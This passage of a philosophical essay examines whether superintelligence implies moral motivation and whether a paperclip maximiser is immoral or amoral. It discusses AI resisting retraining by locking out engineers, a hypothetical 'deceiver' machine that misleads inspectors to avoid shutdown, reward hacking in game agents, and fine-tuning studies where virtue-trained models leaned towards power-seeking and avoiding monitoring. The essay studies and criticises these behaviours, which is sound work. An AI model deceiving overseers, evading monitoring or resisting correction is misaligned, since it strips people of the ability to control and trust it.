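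We could define the phrase independently of the machine's goal, for example as breaking more of the Ten Commandments, or as leaving less pleasure in the world after subtracting suffering. The machine could easily work out that killing everyone would do both, but it would not care, because neither affects the number of games it wins.

To change what the machine does, a truth would have to be independent of its goals and still motivate it to act. Moral truths might do this if moral realism is true, if any sufficiently intelligent being could learn what the moral truths are, and if motivational internalism is true. In its strong form, internalism says that nobody can sincerely judge that she morally ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. Together these claims seem to imply that a superintelligence would have some motivation to act well. Häggström calls this combination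 the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He needs a stronger kind of internalism to conclude that the superintelligence actually would act well, since its desire to win might outweigh a slight moral motivation.

Dung replies that the argument misunderstands internalism. The usual objection to internalism is the amoralist, someone who understands morality well but does not care about it. For example, a professor of ethics might write excellent books about obligation and give her students good advice, but have no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Internalists can accept that she could exist, but they say she isn't making genuine moral judgements. On R. M. Hare's version of this view, she uses "ought" as if in inverted commas, to report what other people call obligatory.

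Her judgements do not count as moral judgements because they do not motivate her, though she may still be intelligent. If she became more intelligent, she might write better books and still not be motivated by her judgements. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitating. Strong internalism implies that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong. But internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement, and it does not predict what an intelligent machine will do.

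A defender of the original argument might answer that this machine would lack moral knowledge, although the second claim says that any sufficiently intelligent being could acquire it. This is correct, but it makes the second claim harder to believe. If knowing that killing is wrong includes being moved by it, skill at reasoning is not enough to know it, just as Prinz's Mary needs more than her library. Otherwise, intelligence might well be enough to acquire the knowledge, but the knowledge might have no effect on what the being does. The argument works only if intelligence alone can produce knowledge that motivates, which is what the sufficiency claim was supposed to establish.

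Some moral realists believe that greater intelligence can bring moral motivation, because they think moral reasons necessarily motivate a fully rational agent. Bostrom can accept this claim about rational agents. He deliberately wrote about intelligence rather than rationality, because some philosophers define "rational" to include caring about the right things. A being could plan superbly without being rational in that sense.

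Each premise has respectable support on its own. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, as Dung reports it, 65.35 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88 per cent towards anti-realism. On moral motivation, 41.18 per cent favoured internalism and 44.80 per cent externalism, which denies that moral judgements necessarily motivate. If the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists also accept only the weaker claim that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximiser may be neither.

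Even if all three claims were true, a morally motivated superintelligence might not be good for humans. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a machine that discovers that only pleasure matters. It might rearrange all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever form produces the most pleasure per kilogram. If only pleasure matters, the machine would be acting morally even though it killed everyone.

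The truth may also lie between the orthogonality thesis and the claim that every intelligent being converges on a single goal. Armstrong suggested to Häggström picturing a machine's goals as moving through the space of possible goals as the machine revises them. The orthogonality thesis would be right if the goals could settle almost anywhere, and the sufficiency claim would be right if they could settle only on the true morality. But they might be able to settle in a limited number of places, some good and some terrible. Greater intelligence would then narrow the range of final goals without ensuring that the remaining ones were moral.

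### Whether moral learning comes with other learning

Perhaps intelligence and morality are separable in principle but normally develop together. In a 2020 passage that Dung quotes, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that learning to respond properly to evidence and to ethical considerations may have a common root. For example, a child has to notice what hurts other people and what they expect of her, both to predict them and to treat them well. If Railton is right, responsiveness to ethics might be "a deep feature of artificial systems with high general intelligence", and removing it would seriously damage their other abilities. He does not claim that superintelligence without morality is impossible.

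Evidence about people gives this hypothesis limited support. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. The forced-choice study found that more intelligent prisoners were better at identifying moral wrongs, but this does not show that they cared about them. Dung discusses Scott Aaronson's argument that intelligence may have helped great scientists to see what was wrong with Nazism, since very few of them supported it. However, the Nazi government drove Jewish scientists out of their posts from 1933, and many who left had no safe alternative. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis.

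Dung's first reply to Railton is that being good at moral reasoning does not make anyone want to act on it. This does not fully answer Railton, because responding properly to ethical considerations sounds like more than reasoning about them. Dung's evidence from AI training is more relevant. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward specified by its designers. Designers can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward that comes often enough for the system to learn from. Some systems trained to play video games became very skilful at collecting points by moving in circles indefinitely, instead of playing properly as their designers wanted.

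Games test a narrow range of abilities, though, and Railton's hypothesis is about general intelligence. Dung acknowledges that nobody knows whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks no matter what it was rewarded for. If only some rewards would work, general ability would place some limits on a system's goals.

Language models are a better test, because they can do many kinds of task. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite evidence that the more capable models now in use tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements. They think most of this correlation comes from the effort companies put into training the models to behave acceptably, which would make it weaker support for Railton than it appears. They add that capable models agree with people less if they never had this training, or if someone has trained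 them further to undo it.

### Small changes in training

Researchers can study a language model's values by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task could make it behave badly in many other situations, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, looked for the opposite effect. They trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, to be helpful without regard to safety, after which more than 90 per cent of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They also wrote four sets of principles, or constitutions. Three drew on consequentialism, Kant's ethics and Aristotle's virtue ethics, and the fourth described an assistant subordinate to human authority. A much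 larger model criticised and rewrote unsafe answers to fit each constitution, and the researchers used the rewritten answers as training examples.

For each constitution, they fine-tuned three versions of the small model. They trained the broad version on 500 safety examples covering many kinds of harm, one narrow version on 500 examples about harassment, and the other narrow version on 500 about illegal acts. They also trained every version on 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness. To test how far the training would generalise, they removed anything about weapons from the harassment examples and anything about misinformation from the examples of illegal acts.

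All the narrow versions became much safer, including on the topics the researchers had removed. Even the worst, a subordinate model trained on harassment, gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original. Some rankings changed between the broad and narrow versions. The virtue model was the safest of the four after broad training, but the consequentialist model was the safest after training on harassment alone.

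In a second test, the researchers examined whether the models had absorbed a particular ethical outlook or had just learned to refuse harmful requests. They asked each model whether it would make each of 360 statements, such as "One has a duty to follow certain moral rules, whatever the consequences." They gave each model up to four points for scoring higher on its own outlook than on the other three, and up to four for scoring higher on that outlook than the other models did.

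| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Kantian | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The score for virtue is weaker evidence of a training effect than the consequentialist and Kantian results, because the original model already tended to agree with statements typical of virtue ethics. The consequentialist and Kantian models moved in opposite directions on following rules, even though their training examples mostly taught both to refuse the same requests.

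These results fit the orthogonality thesis better than the sufficiency claim. A thousand examples made the model much safer, and there is no reason to think they did this by making it much more intelligent. The results suggest that a model's moral dispositions are connected to one another, since training on harassment also affected what it would say about weapons. But Railton's hypothesis is about a connection between morality and general problem-solving. To test it, researchers would have to measure how much general ability a model loses when training makes it behave worse. They would also need larger models, since the one in this study was far less capable than the best current systems.

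### What the models' answers show about motives

Del Pinal and colleagues explain their results with the persona selection model. On this theory, a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on text, and fine-tuning then selects and refines one. Fine-tuning on a few hundred refusals to help with harassment would therefore be enough to select a conscientious character, who would also refuse to help with weapons.

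If the theory is right, the model drew on a conscientious character it had already learned to simulate, among many others, from human writing, rather than working out that harassment is wrong and applying the same reasoning to weapons. A more intelligent model might simulate both saints and murderers more convincingly.

The experiments rule out the simple explanation that the narrow models had only memorised a list of forbidden topics. In this respect the models did better than the second factory machine, whose deduction covered only one harm, poisoning. But nobody could tell from the answers whether a model refused because a weapon might hurt someone. An actor who plays a kind doctor can improvise kind replies to questions that are not in the script, whether or not he cares about patients. We can at least watch how the actor treats people when he goes home, whereas a model outside the test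 only gives us more answers of the same kind.

A model that simulates a caring character may still have concern of its own. A functionalist might say that it has moral motives if the character reliably guides what it does across enough situations, including ones where harming someone would help it with its task. Véliz would deny this, because she thinks a being that feels nothing cannot value anything. Fine-tuning experiments can show how general and stable a disposition is, but they cannot settle this disagreement.

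A companion study, *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026), found that different kinds of good behaviour can conflict. The researchers gave models increasing amounts of training based on the virtue constitution, the subordinate constitution or general principles of helpfulness and harmlessness. Models with more training in virtue were better at refusing harmful requests, but they also became more inclined towards things that might be dangerous in a superintelligence, such as gaining power, improving themselves and avoiding constant human monitoring. The subordinate models were the least inclined towards these things but the easiest for a user to misuse.

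The title overstates the finding. The virtue constitution instructed the models to value autonomy, dignity and their own worth, so they unsurprisingly became less willing to accept control. An account of virtue that put more emphasis on humility might have had a different effect. The study also shows why we need to define "acting well" before we can say whether intelligence leads to it. Some people might think a machine behaves well if it resists an unjust order, while others might think it should always let humans correct it.

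### Whether people expect clever machines to be good

Many people seem to find something like the sufficiency claim natural, whether or not it is true. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total. In several of the studies, some participants read about a man called Tom and others about an AI called OmegaAI. The descriptions included Tom's or OmegaAI's level of intelligence but nothing about values, and participants rated how moral they expected the man or the AI to be. Both Tom and OmegaAI received higher ratings when described as highly intelligent.

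This might only mean that participants expected an intelligent being to understand morality better. In later studies, Myers and Everett therefore defined intelligence as purely instrumental. They asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting good and bad outcomes, and about moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm.

In one of these studies, 362 people read that Tom or OmegaAI began with very low intelligence and then became superhumanly intelligent, Tom by taking a pill and OmegaAI through an advance in machine learning. On a seven-point scale, ratings of moral competence rose by about two and a half points for both. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and about 1.75 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI also rose by about two points, but trust in Tom did not rise significantly. Myers and Everett suggest that people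 find it easier to imagine a clever, cruel man than a deliberately cruel machine.

In the final study, the researchers asked 365 people directly how the increase in intelligence would change Tom or OmegaAI. Participants again expected both moral competence and moral motivation to rise, but competence to rise more. They also expected Tom and OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These last two expectations can both be right, since someone with good intentions can still do more damage if he is more powerful.

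The participants may not have been as wrong as the orthogonality thesis implies. A being of very low intelligence might not understand that others can suffer, so it could hardly want to spare them. Participants could therefore expect such a being to gain some moral motivation as it becomes intelligent, and still think that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for moral motivation. Two of the early studies partly avoid this problem, because they began with an AI comparable to current models and then made it much more intelligent. Participants still rated it as more moral afterwards, but those studies asked only how moral the AI was, so participants might have been thinking of competence rather than motivation.

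People may also have learned from experience that the more capable systems they use behave better. Myers and Everett accept that such judgements could be roughly correct at present, but think people would be relying on the wrong evidence. If the better behaviour comes mostly from safety training, people who judge machines by their intelligence will still trust an intelligent machine when a company leaves that training out.

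## Whether a paperclip maximiser is immoral, amoral or neither

Suppose a company leaves out the safety training and ends up with a paperclip maximiser, which kills ten swimmers while dredging a river for iron. The machine acted immorally if it broke a moral requirement that applied to it. It is amoral if it makes choices but cannot give moral considerations any weight. It is neither if it makes no choices, as with a flood. Which description fits depends on details that the thought experiment usually leaves out.

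### Three machines from an internet forum

In March 2010, readers of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, discussed this question with someone posing as a paperclip maximiser called Clippy. In the thread, *Would you be open to help working through the problem?*, Clippy said it had learned how paperclips evolved and was no longer sure which ones it ought to make. One reader offered to help. Another thought it stupidly dangerous to bargain with Clippy and wanted to switch it off at once. A third also favoured switching it off, but insisted that evil people are people too. The reply was that calling a paperclip maximiser evil is a category error, the mistake of ascribing to something a property that things of its kind cannot have, like calling a number heavy.

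One commenter defended the reply by noting that an asteroid could wipe out all life, a wild animal could eat the most virtuous person in the world, and a virus could destroy humanity, yet none of them would be evil. The commenter thought an evil agent has some mechanism for morality that is badly adjusted, broken or switched off. They cited the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of someone who thinks that beavers are white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds. This person is so far off that their beliefs aren't about beavers at all. Similarly, an agent must be doing something like morality before it can do morality wrong, and having goals is not nearly enough.

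Another reader objected that Clippy has intentions and values, just as a machine that maximised power or pain would, and asked what ingredient was "missing from evil pie". The commenter answered by separating moral values from the values in a utility function. People have feelings about their moral values, judge others for not sharing them and feel guilty about violating them. The numbers in a utility function only determine what a machine does. The answer describes three machines, which we can call the fixed machine, the zealot and the defective machine:

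- The fixed machine has a utility function that counts paperclips, and it has no inner conflict. It is not happy when it makes a paperclip and does not judge anyone for not caring about them. The commenter says it is neither good nor evil.
- The zealot holds paperclips as an ideal. It has other desires that it sometimes has to override, and it condemns those who do not share the ideal. The commenter would call it evil, and compares it to a genocidal dictator who sincerely believes he is doing good.
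- The defective machine has a basic drive to make paperclips and a further mechanism that should have acquired social values and overridden the drive, but this mechanism has failed. The commenter would call this machine evil too, and compares it to a sociopath.

We can add a fourth machine, the deceiver. It reasons about ethics perfectly, but uses its conclusions only to mislead people who might get in its way.

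### The fixed machine

The fixed machine differs from a virus in an important way, because it can foresee that the swimmers will die if it goes on dredging, whereas a virus has no information about the people it kills. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that free will in AI is less far-fetched than people might expect, and cites an earlier argument by Maier that AI systems are choice-making agents to which decision theory applies. If this is right, the fixed machine could choose to dredge in the sense that responsibility requires, and so satisfy the control condition.

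It would still fail the main accounts' tests for moral agency. It cannot judge whether paperclips are worth making, does not care about the swimmers, and cannot treat their deaths as a reason to stop. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) says that capable agents that lack moral autonomy would not count as persons in the Kantian tradition. It adds that this lack makes them more dangerous, because they are less likely to arrive at moral behaviour on their own. The fixed machine could count as a moral agent only under Floridi and Sanders's minimal account, which also counts a heating program as one.

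The same reasoning implies that a machine that maximised pain would not be evil either, which is harder to accept. Its goal is certainly worse than making paperclips. But if it counts screams exactly as the fixed machine counts paperclips, it does not enjoy them as a sadist does, and it has no view about whether its victims have a claim against it. Someone who thinks bad character is just aiming at bad things would still say that the pain maximiser has a bad character, even if nobody can fairly blame it.

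### Wanting to go on wanting paperclips

One could argue that the fixed machine can judge its own goals after all. If engineers try to make it produce vaccines instead, it will lock them out, because it expects to make fewer paperclips if it stops wanting to make them. So it wants to make paperclips, and it also wants that desire to keep controlling what it does. The second desire looks like one of Frankfurt's second-order volitions. If it is one, the machine is a person in his sense and not a wanton.

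People often have second-order volitions for instrumental reasons. A man with a deadline may want to be moved by his desire to work only because he needs the money, and Frankfurt would not call him a wanton for that. So if the machine wants to keep its goal only as a means to more paperclips, that alone does not make it a wanton.

A better reply compares the machine with Frankfurt's willing addict. If the addict's craving disappeared overnight, he would try to get it back, because his delight in being addicted is separate from the craving. If engineers managed to replace the machine's goal of making paperclips with one of making vaccines, it would defend the new goal just as stubbornly and not try to get the old one back, because its wish to keep wanting paperclips was just its desire for paperclips, applied to its own future. Frankfurt thought that persons take sides among their desires.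 This machine has no standpoint apart from its goal from which to take a side, so it cannot consider whether its desire is worth having, although it can calculate how useful the desire is.

Unlike a person, the fixed machine has no other values from which to regret losing its goal. A mother who loves her daughter also wants to go on loving her, partly for the daughter's sake, and she probably could not stop if she tried. Frankfurt himself later argued that there are things people cannot help caring about, and he did not think this made them any less persons. But if the mother woke up one day without that love, she might be horrified. She would remember what it had been like, and might think her daughter deserved better.

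An engineer could easily get round this test. Suppose the machine earns one point for each paperclip and another 500 points for each day that a desire for paperclips controls it. If someone deleted only the point for each paperclip, the machine would want its old desire back, like the willing addict. It would be absurd if one more line of code could turn a wanton into a person. Frankfurt's defenders could say that storing a number does not amount to siding with a desire, but they would then have to explain what does. Watson and Taylor's explanation is that a person judges some desires to be good or unworthy. This is more convincing here than a hierarchy of desires, because adding another number would not enable the machine to make such judgements.

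Clippy described a process that looks more like judgement. When its values gave no clear answer, it worked out which part of its makeup it would lose the most by changing, protected that part, and changed its other values as little as possible. So far, it had concluded that a paperclip must hold sheets together without permanently changing them, except for creases, and must not bend too sharply. It asked whether humans do anything different.

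Up to a point, Clippy resembles a judge who has to apply an old law to a new invention and tries to preserve what matters most in the law. But the judge can also conclude that the law is unjust, whereas Clippy seemed open only to arguments about what a paperclip is. One reader suggested that Clippy might really value elaborate metal structures that preserve information, and that human brains would qualify if "metal" meant any element with more than one proton. Clippy objected that helium has two protons and is not metallic.

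### The zealot and the defective machine

The zealot is closer to a human wrongdoer. It might like watching the swimmers and sometimes be tempted to stop dredging to watch them, but then scold itself for laziness and go back to work. It might also despise people who use staples instead of paperclips. Such a zealot sides with one of its competing desires because it thinks the other unworthy, so it passes Frankfurt's test and makes what Taylor called strong evaluations. Like Cohen's Mafioso, it can judge its goals but judges them badly, at least by human standards.

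The zealot also meets part of the second account. To condemn someone for using staples, it must understand what it means to demand something of somebody, and it presumably knows the difference between a person who has run out of paperclips and one who holds them in contempt. The swimmers' families could therefore make a demand of it in return. But the commenter does not say whether the zealot could ever take someone's suffering as a reason to stop. If it could not, Shoemaker would say that the killing reveals the zealot's character but that the zealot is not accountable for it.

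The zealot's sincerity does not automatically excuse it. We blame a sincere dictator partly because he had plenty of chances to find out that he was wrong. A zealot that was given its ideal by its makers last week and has never heard an argument against it would deserve less blame than one that has heard the arguments and dismissed them. The commenter's moral values also come with feelings such as guilt, so a zealot with such values would satisfy Véliz's requirement as well as Semler's.

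The case for calling the defective machine evil is weaker. The commenter compares it to a sociopath because it belongs to a class of beings that mostly understand morality and are expected to. Suppose a factory makes a thousand dredgers with a mechanism for acquiring social values, and the mechanism fails in one. A rival factory makes a dredger without the mechanism. The defective dredger and the rival's have the same utility function, make the same calculations and kill swimmers in the same circumstances. It would be strange to call the first evil and the second no worse than a virus just because the first factory's other dredgers acquired social values.

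Comparing the dud with other members of its class shows that it is defective. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt is defective as a wolf, yet nobody holds the wolf accountable. Blame should depend on what an agent itself can do. If the mechanism has failed completely, the defective machine is as amoral as the fixed one. If the mechanism works weakly, and the machine has some concern for swimmers that it could have acted on, some blame might be fair, as it is for many psychopaths.

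### The deceiver

Suppose inspectors want to shut down the deceiver. It explains, better than they could, why a swimmer's life matters more than any number of paperclips, and it promises to stop dredging whenever anyone enters the water. After they leave, it keeps dredging even when someone is in the water. A fixed machine would probably become a deceiver if it grew intelligent enough, because knowing what people will object to would help it take their iron.

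The deceiver has nearly everything Semler asks for. It notices what matters morally, has moral concepts, and can explain why an act is wrong and apply the explanation to new cases. But it doesn't treat a swimmer's death as a reason against dredging. It uses moral facts as the torturer uses signs of pain, to get what it already wants. The deceiver is an extreme example of the gap between moral understanding and moral action. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who do not think current AI systems have Rawls's two moral powers, say nobody yet knows how to turn language models' comprehensive moral understanding into wise moral action.

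If the deceiver could act on its moral conclusions but puts paperclips first, it is like the evil person Kant described, and its conduct is immoral. If its design prevents those conclusions from changing its goals, it is amoral, however well it talks about morality. Talbert might still say that it deserves resentment, because it knows the swimmers object and gives their objection no weight. But he was discussing psychopaths, who judge that a victim's objection is unimportant. The deceiver may never judge whether anything is important, and only calculate whether the objection will affect its paperclip output.

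Another reader of the LessWrong thread thought that anything that talks and generally interacts like a person is a person, and concluded that "this clippy is an evil person". The two sides may have been judging different machines. The commenter who denied that paperclip maximisers are evil had the fixed machine in mind, but Clippy spoke like the zealot when it said that, once it had turned everything else into paperclips, its "proud duty" would be to convert itself.

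Other writers require more of a person. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) makes agency only the first of three conditions for being a person, and counts a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses Daniel Dennett's view that all moral agents are intentional systems, meaning systems to which we can ascribe purposes, but that not all intentional systems are moral agents. It suggests that AI agents could have a status similar to that of infants and complex animals. But infants and animals do not hold conversations, so these comparisons do not refute the dissenting reader. The deceptive machine is a better counterexample, because conversation might not distinguish it from a machine that meant what it said.

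The dissenting reader also remarked that "evil" is mostly a word for making other people do what we want. If so, it would be just as appropriate to call a flood evil whenever doing so got people to leave their homes. People can also stop something without calling it evil. Whether switching off a machine would wrong it is a separate question. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) suggests that beings with intentions may have a welfare of their own, so even the fixed machine could conceivably be a moral patient.

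### The verdicts

| | Fixed machine | Zealot | Defective machine | Deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it judge its goals? | No | Yes | No | Only if its conclusions can change them |
| Does it care about others and answer to them? | No | It could answer, but may not care | No | No, though it understands complaints |
| Does it have the functions Semler requires? | No | Probably | No | All but acting on moral reasons |
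| Was the outcome bad? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was the act wrong? | No | Yes | No | Only if it could have acted on moral reasons |
| Is it blameworthy? | No | Yes, if it could have seen its mistake | No | Only if it could have acted on moral reasons |
| Is its character bad? | No | Yes | Faulty, but not wicked | Disputed |
| Verdict | Amoral | Immoral | Amoral | Amoral, or immoral if it could have acted on moral reasons |

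The claim that the fixed machine did nothing wrong can be disputed, since people readily call the acts of simple AI systems wrongful, just as they tell two-year-olds not to kill. But a child can come to understand why it shouldn't kill, whereas no amount of telling would make the fixed machine understand.

### Artificial evil

Philosophers traditionally divide evil into moral evil, such as torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes. Floridi and Sanders propose a third category, artificial evil. They classify agents as natural or artificial, and as autonomous or not. The autonomous agents include people and sharks, which are natural, and robots and software viruses, which are artificial. Floods are natural agents that aren't autonomous, and traffic and pollution are artificial ones. In their scheme, moral evil comes only from natural, autonomous agents who are responsible for it. Sharks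 and floods cause natural evil, and any evil that an artificial agent causes is artificial.

On this view, "evil" applies mainly to actions that do severe and unnecessary damage. An agent is evil only in the derivative sense that it regularly causes such damage, whether or not it understands or intends the harm. Floridi and Sanders would therefore call a fixed machine that kept killing people evil, but they would mean little more than someone who calls a road dangerous. They also conclude that evil can occur without anyone being to blame. The philosopher John Kekes avoids this conclusion by blaming some agents who did not act autonomously, but he has to give up the principle that "ought" implies "can", which Floridi and Sanders keep.

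They are right that a machine can kill ten people without anyone being wicked. But their categories depend partly on where an agent came from. A robot with every ability of a human murderer would still produce only artificial evil, because it is not a natural agent. Calling the deaths artificial evil therefore leaves open whether the machine is more like the zealot or the fixed machine.

### Whether blame passes to the makers

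One objection to the third category is that artificial evil is really moral evil committed by the people who made the machine. Floridi and Sanders accept this for pollution, which depends directly on what people do, but reject it for autonomous programs. They compare the makers of these programs to parents. Parents may be partly to blame for what their child does, but normally the blame does not pass to them.

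The analogy with parents and children fits the zealot best. Parents can stop answering for their children because the children become able to answer for themselves. The fixed machine will never become able to do so, so it is more like a dangerous pet, another of Floridi and Sanders's comparisons. They use it to show that artificial agents are not responsible for what they do, but we usually expect the owner of a dangerous dog to keep it away from people.

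They also point out that someone who gives you a coin is hardly responsible for the decisions you make by tossing it. That is true of an ordinary coin, but makers can be to blame for taking a risk even when they can't predict exactly what will happen. If a company sold a dredger designed to toss a coin whenever it detected a swimmer, and to carry on if the coin landed heads, the company would be responsible for the resulting deaths.

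Floridi and Sanders also support this when they observe that science keeps turning natural evil into moral evil. A death from smallpox used to be a misfortune, but now that people can prevent the disease, they would be to blame if anyone died of it. Artificial evil should turn into moral evil in the same way. The first people to build a machine with a fixed goal might not have known that it could kill people to get iron, but anyone who builds one after reading Bostrom has been warned.

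It is also unclear which people should answer for a machine. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, treats artificial agents that are not responsible for their actions as moral proxies, which extend the agency of the humans they act for. Those humans might be individual users, or designers and regulators, who can control many machines at once. She shows that the choice between these groups matters because they can reasonably want machines to take different attitudes to risk.

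For example, the furnace in the paperclip factory had an expected yield of 1,480 paperclips, against a certain 1,000 from the old line, but it might break down after 100. The owner of a single factory might keep the old line, because making only 100 paperclips would ruin her. A designer whose program runs 10,000 such factories would almost certainly get close to 14.8 million paperclips from the furnaces if they fail independently, compared with 10 million from the old lines. So the designer has good reason to make every machine take the gamble. If one furnace then breaks down and injures a worker, it seems unfair to blame the owner for a choice that she did not control and that makes sense only across thousands of factories. Thoma likewise thinks that responsibility may lie mostly with designers when users cannot change a machine's settings, even if the designers tried to act on the users'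 behalf.

A paperclip maximiser that has escaped control is not acting on anyone's behalf. Its makers did not want the swimmers dead, and it may kill them too. If they are responsible, it is for making and releasing something dangerous, which depends on what they knew and could have prevented. A company that skipped a safety test to save money would be to blame for deaths that the test would have prevented. If its machine was a zealot, the machine might be fully to blame as well. Blaming one does not reduce the other's blame, as in Frankfurt's example of a man who deliberately gets a willing addict hooked.

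There may be nobody to blame in the deceiver's case. Its makers might have tested it for years, hired independent inspectors and found nothing wrong, because it knew what they were looking for. If they took every reasonable precaution, including asking whether they should build it at all, they do not meet the epistemic condition for responsibility. If the machine could never have acted on a moral reason, it is not to blame either. The makers could still owe the swimmers' families compensation, and they would have to switch off every other machine of the same design.

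## Whether calling an act wrong presupposes the judge's own values

The families of the ten swimmers would say that the zealot acted wrongly. The zealot, which holds paperclips as an ideal, might answer that the families are wrong, because they want to stop the dredging and leave usable iron on the riverbed. Each side judges the other by standards that the other rejects. If all we can say for our standards is that they are ours, calling the zealot immoral may only mean that it doesn't want what we want.

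In one sense, anyone who calls an act wrong relies on her own values, because she has to use her own sense of right and wrong to reach that verdict. It does not follow that the verdict is about her, or that her values make it true. A doctor who diagnoses measles relies on her own eyes and training, but her diagnosis is about the patient, and it is false if the rash is really sunburn.

Even if the zealot acted wrongly, the zealot may have no reason to care. Philippa Foot illustrated this in a 1972 article by comparing morality with etiquette. One rule of etiquette is to reply in the third person to an invitation written in the third person. The rule applies even to people who find it silly. They break it when they write back "I'd love to come", but they may have no reason to follow it. Foot thought morality might be like this. What makes a moral judgement true is therefore a separate question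 from whether it gives a reason to everyone it applies to.

### Four answers about truth

Suppose the zealot says "Making paperclips is right", meaning that it is right even when people die for it, and a human says the same.

Moral realists think the sentence is true or false no matter who says it, like a sentence about the depth of the river. Realism is compatible with either, but most realists would call the sentence false.

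On a speaker-relative account, "right" refers to the speaker's own standards. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, compare this with the way ordinary descriptions work. If Jones says that the national president is a crook and Smith says that the national president is not a crook, both may be telling the truth, because they may live in different countries. The speaker's standards need not be their opinions at the time. *Moral Relativism and Moral Realism* (1984) notes that Gilbert Harman, a leading defender of relativism, also included in it theories on which "this is wrong" means that I would feel obliged not to do it if I were normal, impartial and fully informed.

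On an assessor-relative account, a sentence calling an act wrong means the same whoever says it, but its truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. The philosopher John MacFarlane has developed such accounts for words like "tasty". If you hate liquorice, you can say that "Liquorice is tasty" is false, even when the speaker loves it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that "right" refers to a fixed standard found in human values. If so, the zealot's "right" would refer to some other standard.

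The table assumes that human standards forbid killing people for paperclips, and that the moral truth does too, if there is one.

| | When a human says it | When the zealot says it | Does a human who denies it disagree with the zealot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | False | False | Yes |
| Speaker-relative | False | True | No |
| Assessor-relative | False to a human, true to the zealot | False to a human, true to the zealot | Yes |
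| Yudkowsky | False | True, but not about what humans call right | No |

### How right and wrong could be relative

Harman, in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, compares morality with motion. A passenger asleep on a train is still relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and in physics there is no further fact about whether she is really moving. Harman thinks that an act is likewise right or wrong only in relation to a moral framework, which is a set of demands that a person has strong reasons to follow.

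Harman argues that relativism need not make everything people say about right and wrong false, even though most people do not think of morality as relative. People made true statements about motion long before anyone told them that it was relative. They were responding to motion relative to something obvious, usually the ground, without noticing. People who make moral judgements could be responding to a framework in the same way.

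Stephen Stich raised a different difficulty. If Jack truly says that eating meat is wrong, and Jill truly says that it is not wrong, then eating meat seems to be both wrong and not wrong. Harman answers that a sentence one person says truly may not be true when another person says it. When Jack truly says "I am sick", it does not follow that Harman is sick. And if Jill, on Saturn, truly says that Harman is moving, Harman can still deny it, because he is judging motion relative to the earth.

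This avoids the contradiction, but it also removes the disagreement. On this account, Jack and Jill, who thought they were arguing about meat, were each reporting how meat-eating relates to a different framework. The assessor-relative account does better here, because Jack can say that Jill's claim is false. But Jill can say the same of his with equal justification, and neither has made a mistake that a third person would have to recognise.

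Relativists also need to say which framework applies to whom. They have usually had human cultures or groups in mind, and Lu warns that theories designed for human ethics may need substantial revision before they apply to machines. A machine's framework might be that of the society that built it, that of similar machines, or its own alone. The zealot's killings could be wrong relative to the framework of the society that built it but right relative to its own.

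### Hare's question and the realist's answer

Parfit (2006), in *Normativity*, retells a story about the philosopher R. M. Hare, whose young Swiss guest read a book by Albert Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that when people say something matters, they are expressing concern about it. He then pointed out that concern is always somebody's, and the guest was himself concerned about several things.

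If Hare was right, anyone who says that the swimmers' lives matter is expressing her own concern for them, and there is no further fact for the zealot to get wrong. Hare said he did not understand what it would mean for values to be objective. He thought that what objectivists call a moral intuition is the same experience their opponents call an attitude of disapproval.

Derek Parfit replied that objectivists are talking about what they believe, that the act is wrong, and not about the experience of believing it. A woman who says the river is deep expresses a belief, but the river would be deep whether or not she believed it. Parfit shows that Hare misread the objectivists, but showing that their belief is true takes a further argument.

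David Enoch argued in a 2011 book that moral disagreements are not just clashes of preference. If you want to play tennis this afternoon and your friend wants to see a film, it would be wrong to insist on tennis just because you prefer it. You should compromise or toss a coin. But if your friend wants to hurt a dog for fun, you should not compromise by letting him hurt it some of the time. If moral disagreements were only clashes of preference, Enoch argued, we should settle them the way we settle the disagreement about tennis, and clearly we should not.

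The argument works against someone who treats moral convictions like a liking for tennis. But a subjectivist can reply that our concern for the dog, unlike a liking for tennis, is partly a concern about how to settle conflicts like this one. She can care too much about the dog to compromise, without believing that her concern matches anything outside human minds.

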